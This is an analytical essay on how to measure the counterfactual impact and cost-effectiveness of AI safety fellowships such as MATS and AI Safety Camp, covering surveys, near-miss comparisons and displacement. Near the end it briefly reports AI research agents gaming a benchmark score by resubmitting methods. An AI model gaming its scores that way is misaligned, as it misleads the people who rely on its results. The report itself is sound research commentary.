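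A paper that exists only because of a fellowship does not always add one to the total, because its author might otherwise have written a different paper. Alumni who enjoyed the programme may also give it too much credit.

Kidd says MATS mainly tries to get talented people into AI safety careers faster, and does not aim to be the sole reason anyone is hired. He adds that the best applicants would presumably take a better offer if they had one. This suggests that MATS was their best option at the time, though some might have had a better one six months later. The survey results on speed are lower than the 78%, with 10% of alumni saying MATS brought their publication forward by more than six months and 14% saying by one to six months. Only 8% said MATS made the quality "much higher".

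The answers can also contradict each other. An alumnus who had organised two conferences said that probably no version of this would have happened without MATS, but also that MATS had sped it up, both by less than six months and by more. MATS can't have sped up something that would never have happened without it, though the two conferences might explain the two lengths of time. It would be clearer to ask first how likely the outcome was without MATS, and then how much later it would have happened.

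Some alumni reported drawbacks. One believed they would have improved more as an engineer by staying in their old job. Another said the experience had been slightly negative overall and had slowed their involvement in AI safety. A third probably would not have gone into technical research without MATS, but was less than 70% sure the change was for the better. A large counterfactual effect on someone's career is therefore not necessarily a good one.

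### Fellows who would have come unpaid

In the same survey, 30% of alumni said they would have taken part without a stipend. In an earlier survey, 35% said this, and the average alumnus was willing to come for $2,160 a month. After that survey, MATS cut its stipend from $40 an hour to $30 an hour ($4,800 a month), which let it accept about 18 more fellows.

Laura Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist who audited 17 AI safety talent programmes in 2026, thinks the 30% figure may be the most significant finding in MATS's report. People keen enough to do a research fellowship unpaid are the most likely to enter alignment research without one. The results MATS credits to its programme may therefore come from its selection of applicants.

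Even without a stipend, fellows would have had housing, meals, an office and a mentor, and some had savings or a job to return to. The 30% valued the programme's support enough to give up a summer's or winter's pay for it. For them, a grant to work alone might have been a poor substitute, so their answer is some evidence that fellowships offer more than a salary. The evidence is weak because alumni answered after learning what the programme was worth to them. The survey also missed people who couldn't afford to come on the stipend, since they never became alumni.

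The MATS selection analysis treats the 2025 survey, which has a similar bias, as evidence about the upper bound of the programme's impact. Self-reports usually overstate impact, but they are not a strict upper bound, because an alumnus may never learn that a mentor's private recommendation got them a job.

### Arb Research's assessment of AI Safety Camp

AI Safety Camp is the only programme in Thomas-Walters's audit that had commissioned an outside assessment and published it in full. It hired Arb Research, which surveyed alumni, looked at their later careers, and tried to identify people who would not otherwise have become AI safety researchers. Arb estimated that they made up 5 to 10% of participants. By then, AI Safety Camp had run eight editions with 251 participants, so the estimate implies about 13 to 25 additional researchers.

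AI Safety Camp reported a preliminary cost of roughly $12,000 to $30,000 per new researcher, based on spending of $600 to $3,000 per participant. The low end matches $600 divided by a 5% success rate, and the high end matches $3,000 divided by a 10% success rate. This pairing makes sense if cheap online camps produced fewer researchers per participant than expensive in-person ones. If cost and success rate could vary independently, the range would be $6,000 to $60,000.

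Arb did not compare participants with similar people who did not attend. It acknowledged that the Camp attracts people already interested in AI safety, so some who became much more involved afterwards might have done so anyway. One account that supports the estimate comes from an interpretability researcher at Apollo Research, who said that the Camp got him into the field and that he knew of no other formal programme that could have done so. He was also the private donor who gave the Camp €5,000 when it ran short of money, so although he was sincere, he was not neutral.

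Critics questioned whether an assessment commissioned by the Camp could be independent. The organisers agreed that readers should treat it with some skepticism. They said Arb had appointed a main evaluator with no connection to the Camp, although another member of Arb's team had taken part in early editions.

One critic also objected to counting researchers, arguing that if a few people produce most of the valuable research, the total value of alumni's work matters more than how many alumni become researchers. The critic found only two papers from 2022 or later on the Camp's list, neither at a top conference. A Camp organiser replied that most of the benefit comes from what people learn, and that the list left out papers alumni wrote afterwards. She had asked Arb to interview the most successful alumni about how much the Camp had mattered to them. Such interviews would help address the concern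 that a few people produce most of the value, but they would again rely on self-report.

A past average can also be a bad guide to the next edition. In the discussion of AI Safety Camp's appeal, an evaluator for the Long-Term Future Fund said he felt good about the fund's grants to early camps. He had recommended against funding a later one because he thought its project leaders were markedly worse. If he was right, $12,000 to $30,000 per new researcher might be accurate for the early camps but too low for a later one.

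The Camp's organisers also defended accepting people whom MATS would reject. They argued that funding only programmes like MATS makes sense if only the most talented people matter and those programmes never reject anyone worth accepting. They found the second assumption absurd, and pointed out that some of their participants go on to MATS. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo, who did both, said that the Camp influenced his decision to go deeper into AI safety, but that MATS had a larger effect on him.

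An easier check is to record how many participants already work in the field when they apply, which doesn't require alumni to guess what they would have done without the programme. The organisers of an early online alignment course did this and found only 18 of 342, or 5%. Any later rise still includes people who would have moved into AI safety without the course. Jamie Bernardi, who helped run it, has acknowledged this problem, since people take a course because they are already interested in the subject.

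### A model of research years

The Center for AI Safety's *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* estimates how much research a programme's participants would do over their careers with and without the programme, and converts this into *quality-adjusted research years*. One such year is a full-time year of present-day work by a research scientist of average ability, at the peak of their productivity, on a subject as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness (making models hard to fool with malicious inputs).

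For each participant, the number of research years is

Q = S × A × ∫ h(t) r(t) p(t) d(t) k(t) dt, from t = 0 to t = 60

S is the value of the person's role (1 for a research scientist, 10 for a professor, and 0.1 for an engineer or PhD student). A is the person's ability compared with the average machine-learning researcher. Inside the integral, h is the share of full-time hours spent on research, r is relevance, p is productivity compared with the person's peak, d is the discount for later work, and k is the chance that the person still works in AI. The benefit of a programme is the total Q with it minus the total Q without it.

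The simplest example is a programme that spends $200,000 on 10 undergraduates. Each has a 2% chance of becoming a research scientist, and those who do would work from year 2 to year 60. Without the programme, they would work on subjects with no relevance to safety, so r would be 0 instead of 1. With no discounting and everything else constant, each student adds 0.02 × 58 = 1.16 research years. Ten students add 11.6, or 58 per million dollars.

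The full model covers four student programmes. The one most like a mentored fellowship is a $50,000 scheme that pays stipends to undergraduates with research opportunities in machine-learning safety. The table shows how the estimate for this scheme changes as the model adds more factors.

| Factors included | Research years gained | Per $1 million |
|---|---|---|
| Cost and number of students | 28 | 560 |
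| Adding the chance of a research career and the value of each role | 130 | 2,600 |
| Adding ability and relevance | 900 | 18,000 |
| Adding productivity, leaving AI, and discounting | 17 | 340 |

The 28 research years in the top row imply about 24 students, at 1.16 research years each. The estimate then rises to 32 times its starting value before falling below where it started.

The Center for AI Safety also uses the model to compare training with paying a researcher directly. For $500,000, a funder could hire a scientist for a year to work on safety instead of something irrelevant. The Center assumes that this scientist has 10 times average ability and works on a subject 10 times as relevant as adversarial robustness. The year therefore counts as 100 research years, which small adjustments reduce to 84, or about 170 per million dollars.

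In the model, the undergraduate stipends are twice as cost-effective as the scientist, but this depends on counting changes to students' whole careers and only one year of benefit from the scientist. Doubling the scientist's assumed ability would also erase the difference. One reader could not find the assumed tenfold ability in the published code.

The absolute figures depend heavily on the discount rate. The Center for AI Safety treats research as losing 20% of its value for each year of delay, partly because early work can shape a small field. Research five years away is then worth 33% as much as research now, and research ten years away 11%. The rate also affects how much Kidd's claim about speed could matter. At 20%, a fellowship that starts a career a year early and changes nothing else adds about a fifth of the value of the whole career. Without discounting, starting a 40-year career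 a year early and retiring on the same date would add only about a fortieth.

The model is even more sensitive to relevance. Its results could differ by a factor of 1,000 between two plausible views of which research matters. Funders who disagree about whether interpretability is nearly useless or essential would therefore learn little from each other's estimates.

The model's main weakness is that it doesn't measure the counterfactual. Its builders had to guess what each programme's participants would do with and without the programme, based mostly on surveys of practitioners and the judgement of staff. They describe most of the assumptions as first guesses made after a short moment of thought. The Atlas Fellowship's main organisers were too busy to discuss its figures with them. Funders can use the model to find out which assumptions matter, but not whether a fellowship works.

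### The audit of 17 programmes

Thomas-Walters was new to AI safety and had no connection to the programmes she audited. She used AI tools to search their public documents, then checked every figure against the original page. The programmes included MATS, the Anthropic Fellows Program, LASR Labs, SPAR, Astra, AI Safety Camp and some introductory courses.

| What the programme had published | Number out of 17 |
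|---|---|
| A comparison group of any kind, including rejected applicants | 0 |
| Outcome measures fixed before a cohort began | 0 |
| The response rate of the survey behind its claims | 2 |
| A full cost per outcome | 1 |
| Caveats about method next to its headline figure | 2 |

Every programme that mentioned its counterfactual impact had asked participants to estimate it. The audit shows how little evidence is public, but not that the programmes have no effect or that nobody has studied them. Kidd replied that Coefficient Giving had carried out several detailed investigations of MATS and never shared them publicly. Others in the discussion pointed out that choosing between grants, as a grantmaker does, is different from measuring a programme's effect. Other funders can't tell whether the investigations included a comparison unless they are published.

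She also thought rigour appeared to fall as funding rose. Her main examples are the Camp, which had an outside assessment on a small budget, and BlueDot Impact, which runs courses and has raised $35 million. BlueDot claims that 25% of its graduates "land impactful roles within six months", without defining those roles. But MATS is one of the best-funded programmes and, by her own account, one of the most transparent. Kidd suggested instead that the Camp was open because it was struggling to raise money and needed the assessment.

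None of the 17 had published anything on displacement. Suppose 80 of 100 fellows get jobs in the field, half of them would have done so without the programme, and equally good candidates would otherwise have filled half of the remaining jobs. The programme has then added 20 people to the field, not 80. Only employers can say much about the other candidates. Thomas-Walters suggests asking hiring managers what they would have done if the successful applicant had not applied.

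Displacement is probably more common when there are many junior candidates. The audit cites an estimate by Weronika Żurek that 2,000 to 2,500 fellows will graduate from research programmes in 2026, while the field is short of senior mentors and experienced managers. But a fellowship that helps employers find the best candidates faster is useful even if it adds nobody to the field. Some of the apparent selection effect could therefore be a service to employers, though a placement rate doesn't measure its value.

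ML4Good, which runs short AI safety bootcamps, responded to the audit by publishing an impact assessment it had previously used in a funding application. It said the assessment included a response rate, an attempt to adjust for people who didn't answer, a full cost per outcome and caveats. ML4Good had fixed its outcome measures before surveying alumni, though not before the bootcamps ran. The assessment had no comparison group, but ML4Good aimed to include one for its next cohort. Each bootcamp cost about €30,000 for around 20 participants, or €1,500 per person, so careful reporting doesn't seem to require a large budget.

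Thomas-Walters proposed comparing fellows with applicants who narrowly missed a place, but MATS doubted that some versions of the study would be worth the time.

### What a fellow costs

Stipends and compute are the easiest costs to compare. The figures below assume that fellows use their whole compute allowance.

| Programme | Length | Stipend | Compute | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATS, summer 2026 | 12 weeks | $15,000 | $12,000 | $27,000 |
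| MATS, technical streams from January 2027 | 12 weeks | $19,200 | $44,000 | $63,000 |
| Anthropic | 4 months | $65,000 | $60,000 | $125,000 |
| OpenAI | 21 weeks | $79,000 | $71,000 | $150,000 |

The MATS figures leave out the extension, which lasts 6 to 12 months and adds $46,080 to $92,160 at $7,680 a month. A summer 2026 fellow who does an extension therefore costs at least $73,000 to $119,000, not counting compute during the extension.

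AI Safety Camp is far cheaper. It proposed a budget of $313,000 for about 160 people in its tenth edition, or roughly $2,000 each, including organisers' pay. It also offered a minimal version for $58,000 with no stipends. Its past spending understates the real cost, because two organisers ran the ninth edition as volunteers.

Hobbhahn guessed that the Camp was about 50 times cheaper than MATS. One reader multiplied Arb's estimate by 50 and got $600,000 to $1.5 million per new researcher at MATS. That would be right only if MATS had the same 5 to 10% success rate as the Camp. The cost per additional researcher is the cost per fellow divided by the share of fellows who become researchers and otherwise would not have. At $73,000 per fellow, a share of 50% gives $146,000 and a share of 10% gives $730,000. No public evidence is good enough to choose between these two figures.

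Even if every MATS fellow were an additional researcher, MATS would cost more per additional researcher than the Camp's $12,000 to $30,000. Its higher cost has to be justified by its fellows doing better research, starting sooner or founding important organisations.

The totals in the table also omit housing, meals, travel, offices and staff, including research managers. In winter 2023–24, the median fellow told MATS that the research managers' support was worth $1,000 and had helped them get 10% more done. Selection also takes up applicants' time. If each of the 2,203 applicants for summer 2026 spent five hours applying, they spent about 11,000 hours, or more than five full-time years.

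Mentors' time is probably the largest input missing from MATS's cost per fellow, because MATS doesn't pay its mentors. When MATS surveyed its mentors that winter, 95% said that taking another fellow would slow progress on their own projects, and 74% said that mentoring had taken time from the same projects they pursued outside MATS. Some would otherwise have mentored in another programme, so other programmes lost some of the mentoring that MATS gained.

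The Center for AI Safety's weights give a rough idea of how much mentors' time could matter. If a fellow counts as a PhD student, 480 hours of the fellow's work are worth 48 hours of a research scientist's. Twelve hours from a mentor who counts as a scientist would be worth a quarter of that. If the mentor counts as a professor, the same 12 hours are worth 120 scientist hours, more than twice what the fellow produces. The fellowship would then reduce the total amount of research while it ran, and the fellow's later career would have to make up the difference.

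This calculation treats all of the mentor's time as lost to research, which is too pessimistic. Mentors often said that taking fellows helped them make progress on their own projects, and they estimated that their mentoring had improved by 18% on average. A better estimate would require mentors to record how many hours they spend on each fellow and what they would otherwise have worked on.

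## How a comparison with rejected applicants would work

Every selective fellowship turns away some people who almost got in. If these near-miss applicants later do nearly as well as the fellows, the programme probably made little difference to its fellows' careers. If they do much worse, the programme may have made a large difference. Laura Thomas-Walters proposed this comparison after finding in her audit that no programme had published one.

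### The study, step by step

The programme first defines the outcome it will measure. Thomas-Walters suggests asking whether each person works full-time on AI safety 18 months after the admission decision, with publications as a secondary measure. The programme has to decide in advance how to count borderline cases, such as safety jobs at frontier labs and people who are in another fellowship at 18 months. It should then publish the definition and the planned analysis before anyone sees the results. Otherwise, as one participant in the discussion of her proposal pointed out, it could run the study privately and release it only if the results were flattering.

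Next, the programme uses its past admission scores to identify the applicants just above and just below the admission cutoff. Because applicants supplied this information to get a place, not to take part in research, the programme needs either their consent to the new use or a documented legal basis for proceeding without it. It should also remove names before the analysis. For future cohorts, a consent checkbox on the application form would be enough.

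A researcher then looks up both groups in public records such as LinkedIn and conference proceedings. One person can go through hundreds of profiles, as Clay did with more than 600 for *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* But Clay looked at people whose profiles named a fellowship, which near misses' profiles won't do, so the researcher has to search for everyone by name. Finding a larger share of one group than of the other could create a false result. Suppose 70% of both groups work in the field, but the researcher finds all of the fellows and only 80% of the near misses, and assumes that anyone not found has left. The near misses' rate would then appear to be 56%, and the programme would seem to have a 14-point benefit that doesn't exist.

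The person who decides which jobs count should not know whom the programme admitted. Since many profiles list the fellowship, a colleague would first copy out only the title, employer and description of the job each applicant held at 18 months. A second person could independently classify some of the same jobs, to check that the definition is clear enough for two people to agree.

Finally, the analysis should keep everyone in the group to which the original decision assigned them, including people who declined an offer and near misses who got in later. There may be many such late entrants, since MATS found that returning applicants do better than first-timers. If 30% of the near misses eventually became fellows, a true benefit of 10 percentage points would appear as a gap of only 7, and the study would need about twice as many people to detect it. Moving the late entrants into the fellows'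 group would be worse, because it would remove some of the most persistent people from the comparison group.

### How many people the study needs

MATS made offers to 126 people in summer 2026. The obvious comparison group is the 63 people on the waitlist, because at least one stream wanted each of them enough to rank them. Nobody knows how many of the waitlisted people will be working full-time in AI safety 18 months later, but suppose it is 70%.

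Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, and accept a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is none. For two groups of n people with success rates p₁ and p₂, this requires roughly

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

With rates of 70% and 80%, n is 7.85 × (0.21 + 0.16) / 0.01, or about 290.

| Near misses' success rate | Fellows' success rate | People needed in each group |
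|---|---|---|
| 70% | 75% | 1,250 |
| 70% | 80% | 290 |
| 70% | 85% | 120 |
| 70% | 90% | 60 |

A study of one MATS cohort can therefore reliably detect only a gap of about 20 points or more. If the true gap were 10 points, a study of the summer 2026 cohort would have about a 30% chance of detecting it. Even if it measured exactly 80% against 70%, the 95% confidence interval would run from about −3 to +23 points. Such a result would not be evidence that MATS has no effect. Only a measured gap of at least 13 points would be statistically significant, so any significant result would overstate a true gap of 10 points.

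MATS could enlarge the comparison group by adding the 330 people whom a stream invited to a work test or interview but did not rank. A study of one cohort could then detect a gap of about 13 points. But mentors considered these people weaker, so more of any gap would come from selection rather than from the fellowship.

Collecting more near misses is better. With two offers for every waitlisted person, as in summer 2026, detecting a 10-point gap takes about 455 offers and 230 waitlisted people, or four cohorts the size of that summer's. LASR Labs, which has 12 to 16 fellows at a time, would need about twenty cohorts. Thomas-Walters therefore wants programmes to pool their data. Ten programmes with 30 fellows and 30 near misses each would be enough if they all measured the same outcome and compared fellows only with near misses from the same programme.

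Pooling would give an average across fellowships but would show little about any one of them. The programmes would also need to match people across their records, since someone who narrowly missed MATS may have got into LASR Labs the same year. Kairos, which runs AI safety talent programmes, is building a shared database of participants and job applicants who agree to be included. This database could provide part of what such a study needs.

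### Regression discontinuity

Fellows and waitlisted applicants still differ a little, because mentors preferred the fellows. A regression discontinuity design deals with this by using the scores. The researcher plots later success against admission score and looks for a jump at the cut-off. Ability should rise smoothly with the score, so a sudden jump in success at the exact point where the programme starts admitting people is probably the programme's effect:

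effect = success rate just above the cut-off − success rate just below it

Thomas-Walters argues that admission scores suit this design well. They separate strong applicants from weak ones, but the order of applicants within a few points of the cut-off is close to random.

This design needs a large sample. Suppose scores are spread evenly, half of the people are above the cut-off, and success rises in a straight line with the score. The correlation between score and admission is then 0.87, so the score explains three quarters of the variation in admission. Only the remaining quarter helps to estimate the effect of admission, so the study needs four times as many people, or about 1,160 in each group, to detect a 10-point gap.

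A more basic problem for MATS is that it has no single cut-off, because each stream makes its own list. MATS's *How consistent are streams with the central composite?* correlates each stream's ranking with the central application score, for the 25 streams that ranked at least five people. The correlations run from −0.60 to +0.88. Some of this spread is chance, since each stream ranked only 5 to 24 people. But the average is only 0.15, so among the people mentors wanted, the central score barely predicts how they were ranked.

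An applicant can also face many cut-offs at once. Some apply to one or two streams and others to more than 20, according to MATS's *Does applying to more streams improve an applicant's chances?*. Someone who just missed a place in one stream may have ranked first in another.

Earlier in the process, MATS applies one real cut-off, using the central score to decide which applicants reach the streams. The cut-off is not sharp, because MATS advanced some applicants who scored below it. One group advanced because a language model recommended them for particular streams. MATS's *Did the special-advance pathways add value?* reports that streams later ranked about 11% of this group, compared with about 19% of applicants who advanced normally.

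Researchers can still estimate the fellowship's effect from a blurred cut-off by dividing the jump in the success rate by the jump in the chance of admission. But at MATS, the chance of admission jumps only slightly at the cut-off. Streams ranked about 19% of the applicants who advanced normally, and about two thirds of ranked applicants got offers. The average applicant who cleared the central cut-off therefore had about a 13% chance of a place, and a borderline one probably had less. If the fellowship raised a participant's chance of success by 10 percentage points, the success rate at the cut-off would rise by at most about 1.3 points. Detecting that would take roughly 20,000 or more people on each side of the cut-off, and MATS had 2,203 applicants in total.

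A simpler approach, which fits the way mentors choose, is to compare the last person to get an offer in each stream with the first who did not. If all 25 streams provided one such pair per cohort, MATS would need about twelve cohorts, or four years at its current three cohorts a year, to detect a 10-point gap. Using everyone on each stream's list would be faster, but the people further from the cutoff would be less alike.

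MATS could check how alike the groups were by comparing what they had published before applying. It could also compare each stream's first choice with its last. If the two later do equally well, mentors' rankings are probably not very informative, and the waitlist is a fair comparison group.

### Near misses in other fields

Research funders have data better suited to this design, and studies of that data are a useful guide to what a fellowship study might find. *The Matthew effect in science funding* (Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt, 2018) examined a Dutch grant of €250,000 for people who had recently finished a PhD. The funder ranked the proposals and funded the ones above a strict cutoff. The study compared applicants one or two places above the cutoff, who won the grant, with those one or two places below, who did not.

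| Later outcome | Just missed | Just won |
|---|---|---|
| Applied for a mid-career grant | 40% | 59% |
| Won a mid-career grant | 10% | 26% |
| Held a full professorship in 2018 | 19% | 28% |

After eight years, the narrow winners had received about €180,000 more in later funding than the narrow losers, not counting the first grant. Part of the reason is that the losers applied less often. If they had applied for mid-career grants as often as the winners, the 16-point gap in the share who won one would have been roughly a third to a half smaller. Among those who did apply, about 44% of the earlier winners succeeded, compared with 25% of the earlier losers.

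But Bol and colleagues found no jump in publications or citations at the funding cutoff. The grant improved people's careers without measurably improving their research, and the same could be true of a fellowship. A study that measured only jobs would count a fellowship as a success even if it helped people only as a credential, so the study also needs to measure publications and include some independent judgement of their quality.

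The Dutch result may also be unusually large. The Research on Research Institute repeated the analysis with more than 100,000 applications to 14 programmes run by six funders (*Largest study of its kind shows that the ‘Matthew effect’ in science*). Across all applicants, 26% of those who won early funding later won more, compared with 15% of those who did not. Among applicants close to the funding cutoff, the figures were 20% and 18%. Most of the 11-point gap therefore came from differences between the applicants, and the remaining 2 points could be chance. Comparing fellows with all rejected applicants, instead of near misses, could produce a similarly large error. The funders analysed their records together on a secure platform, which shows that organisations can pool confidential application data.

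*Early-career setback and future career impact* (Wang, Jones and Wang, 2019) compared 561 junior scientists who narrowly won a grant from the US National Institutes of Health, worth $1.3 million on average, with 623 who narrowly missed one. The two groups had been similar on 11 characteristics, including past publications. A near miss raised the chance of disappearing from the agency's records by about 13 percentage points. Surprisingly, the near misses who stayed wrote better-cited papers. In the first five years, 16.1% of their papers were among the 5% most cited in their field, compared with 13.3% for the winners.

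Wang and colleagues think failure made some people stronger, but the weaker scientists may have left instead. The team tested this by removing winners with few highly cited papers until both groups had lost the same share of people, and the near misses still did better. RoRI nevertheless thinks selection is the likelier explanation, because rejected people are more likely to apply again if their research has gone well in the meantime. Looking across funders, it found little robust evidence that failure helps.

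A fellowship study should count everyone, including the people who left the field. If MATS compared its fellows only with narrowly rejected applicants who were still doing alignment research, the comparison group would include only the most determined and successful of those applicants, and MATS could wrongly conclude that rejection is good for people.

### Kidd's objections

Ryan Kidd of MATS replied to Thomas-Walters at length, but most of his objections were to a different study that another participant in the discussion had suggested, which would admit people at random for one round.

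Kidd first argued that MATS mainly aims to get people into the field faster, so a study of whether they enter it at all could miss most of the benefit. Thomas-Walters replied that this makes the comparison easier, because a study can measure the time until someone's first safety job. If that time had a standard deviation of 12 months, a study of a single cohort could detect an average speedup of about five months. The analysis would have to account for people who never get such a job, for example by comparing the share of each group who have one after 6, 12 and 18 months.

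He also stressed that mentors choose the fellows. Kidd calls mentors MATS's main client. They are unpaid, the best of them want to work only with the best applicants, and MATS can't make them accept anyone else. This is a serious problem for a randomized trial, but Thomas-Walters pointed out that it doesn't affect a study of past decisions, because no mentor has to take a fellow they did not choose.

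Delay is another problem. Kidd expects artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can, within a few years, and writes that MATS's most important results take 6 to 18 months to appear. Studying past applicants avoids most of this wait, since as of October 2026, 18 months have already passed for everyone MATS turned down by April 2025. But applicants from before summer 2026 have no common score, and 18-month outcomes for later applicants won't be available until the second half of 2027. A study that started now would have to use the streams' own lists and whatever scores reviewers gave at the time.

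The strongest objection to the near-miss design is that a few people may produce most of a programme's value. Someone who selects participants for ML4Good's bootcamps said that the best three participants in a bootcamp often have more impact than the other twelve combined. A comparison at the cut-off would never include them, because applicants that good are not borderline.

Thomas-Walters replied that the strongest applicants are also the most likely to succeed without help, so the programme may make less difference to them than to borderline applicants. She is probably right about their chances of getting a job. But a small increase in an exceptional person's chances could still be worth more than a large increase in a borderline applicant's. If a future founder's work is worth 100 units and the fellowship raises their chance of doing it by 5 points, the gain is 5 units. If a borderline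 fellow's work is worth 1 unit and the fellowship raises their chance of doing it by 30 points, the gain is 0.3 units.

A near-miss study therefore estimates what MATS would gain by admitting slightly more people, or lose by admitting slightly fewer. This is worth knowing because MATS has been expanding quickly. The study doesn't answer the broader question of whether MATS should exist, which detailed case studies of the most successful alumni can address.

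Kidd also doubted that an outside evaluator would know enough about AI safety strategy. Nobody can observe how much a programme has reduced the risk from AI, and he thinks the obvious short-term measures could be very misleading. Others answered that judging which outcomes are good and measuring a programme's effect on them are separate skills. An evaluator could work out how many extra people entered the field without deciding how much their research was worth.

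### Drawing lots between close candidates

A lottery would give a clearer answer than any study of past decisions, because only chance would determine who got a place. It would also need about a quarter as many people as a regression discontinuity study. Some research funders already use a version called partial randomisation. They fund the clearly best proposals, reject the clearly worst, and draw lots among those near the cutoff.

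MATS could run this comparison without overruling its mentors. A mentor with one place left would name two applicants they would be equally happy to take, and MATS would pick one at random. Each pick would give one fellow and one rejected applicant to compare them with. If mentors filled 30 places in each cohort this way, MATS would have enough people to detect a 10-point gap after about ten cohorts. If they filled all 120 places this way, it would take between two and three cohorts.

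Kidd worries that slightly worse fellows would waste the best mentors' time, which would be bad if every cohort matters. The loss should be small when the candidates are that close, and MATS's own analysis suggests that nobody can rank close candidates accurately. The mentors who are most confident in their rankings could opt out.

Some participants in the discussion thought it unfair to reject someone by lottery at an important point in their career. Others replied that a noisy selection process already rejects people by chance, though not openly, and that a lottery is fair if applicants know about it in advance. One participant suggested giving losers a certificate stating that MATS had selected them but they had lost the draw.

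The certificate would also make the study more informative. Fellowships help their alumni partly because employers know they got in. If the losers could show employers the same thing, any remaining gap between them and the fellows would come mostly from the training, the contacts and the mentor's reference. MATS could give certificates to a random half of the losers and compare the two halves to measure how much proof of selection helps on its own.

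### Would someone else have filled the job?

Even a perfect lottery would not detect displacement, and it could make displacement look like success. Suppose 100 fellows and 100 near misses apply for the same 140 jobs. Without the programme, employers would hire 70 from each group. With it, they prefer the fellows and hire 80 of them and 60 near misses. The study would find a gap of 20 percentage points, even though the total number of people hired is still 140.

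To find out whether this happens, someone has to ask hiring managers Thomas-Walters's question when they hire an alumnus, and also ask who the other finalists were. If they would otherwise have left the job empty, the field has gained a worker. If they would have hired someone nearly as good, the field has gained only the difference between the two. If they would have searched for another three months, it has gained about three months of work.

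Even when the employer had a good runner-up, the field still gained a person if the runner-up took another safety job that would otherwise have stayed empty.

Hiring records could provide stronger evidence. Jobs that stay open for months, or that employers advertise repeatedly, suggest a shortage of suitable applicants. If a job has several excellent finalists, one more applicant probably makes little difference. The only organisation Thomas-Walters found that comes close to addressing this question is 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice. It reported 15 cases in which its headhunting led an organisation to hire someone it wasn't already considering.

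### Which people the field lacks

Displacement is most likely among junior researchers, if Weronika Żurek is right that 2,000 to 2,500 fellows will finish research programmes in 2026 and that senior people are scarcer. She based her conclusions about shortages on a spring 2026 review of what organisations had written about hiring in AI safety over roughly three years.

Besides senior researchers, the field is short of research managers, who need not be excellent researchers themselves; experienced heads of operations, without whom an organisation may be unable to grow; and people who understand both the technology and how governments work. It has perhaps 30 to 60 grantmakers in total. Many generalist jobs attract hundreds of applicants, but almost none meet the employer's requirements. Żurek was less sure about founders, and found no solid evidence that there are too few.

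She acknowledges weaknesses in her review. She had been in AI safety for about four months, few organisations publish their hiring needs, and much of what she read came from a handful of sources, including MATS and Kidd.

MATS's late 2025 interviews with employers and funders are one of those sources, so they provide only partly independent support. MATS concluded from them that a lack of supervisors limits hiring. If that is right, another hundred junior graduates would mostly compete for a fixed number of jobs, and a programme could help more by preparing people who will soon be able to supervise others.

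The interviews also give some reason to value what fellowships already do, because employers trusted direct experience of working with someone, or a reference from a researcher they knew, more than publications or job interviews. But they said three months is often too short to tell who can work independently and who does well only under close supervision. Some would have preferred four-week trials, which could assess four or five times as many people but would produce less research.

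### Junior work and automated researchers

Employers told MATS that they still want people who can run experiments quickly, but expect to need fewer juniors for such work within two to five years as AI takes over more of it. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) gives an idea of how this could happen. In the study, AI agents looked for ways to train ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and sycophancy, out of small models. Chen did the work as an Anthropic fellow.

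Five Claude Opus 4.8 agents worked on each problem in parallel. They read the literature, proposed a training method, tested it for about half an hour on one graphics processor, and used the score to choose their next attempt. Twenty-eight people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety each had up to eight hours to propose a method for one problem from a subset of seven. The agents' best method beat the best human proposal on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours.

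Those 6.4 hours cost around $130 for the team, at about $4 an hour for each agent, not counting the graphics processors. Eight hours from one of the researchers cost $1,200, at $150 an hour.

Chen and colleagues accept that the comparison was unfair to the human researchers, who had one attempt and could not revise it, while the agents' result was the best of about 150. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score, and the human proposals closed 20% on average. But Anthropic reports that the best agent method was only 20% better than the best human one, so much of the difference came from comparing a best result with an average.

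The agents were also given problems with a clear score. People had chosen the ten behaviours and checked the benchmarks, and the agents' work didn't test whether those were the right things to measure. Agents tried to cheat in 2.4% of the attempts, usually by resubmitting the same method to get a higher score by chance, so someone has to check their work.

Still, many fellowship projects look a lot like what the agents did. A newcomer takes an established problem, tries variations on a known method and reports which one scores best. If agents can do this for a few dollars an hour, employers will have less reason to hire people for it, and a fellowship that mainly teaches it will prepare people for jobs that are disappearing.

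The study gives only limited support to the view of employers in MATS's interviews that research taste will become more valuable. In 30 further runs, agents that started from a human researcher's idea did no better than in 30 runs where they chose their own direction. So guidance from experienced people added nothing measurable on problems with a clear score. Their judgement may matter more in deciding which problems to work on and whether a score is meaningful, but the study did not test this.

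Automation could also increase the demand for people, at least for a while. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, an earlier study of AI agents, Wen, Qiu and colleagues wrote that they had far more promising research directions than researchers to pursue them. If automated experiments make more of those directions worth trying, organisations may need more people to choose among them and check the results. When asking hiring managers about the runner-up, an evaluator could include "we would have given the work to an AI agent" as a possible answer, which would help show whether automation is increasing or reducing the demand for people.
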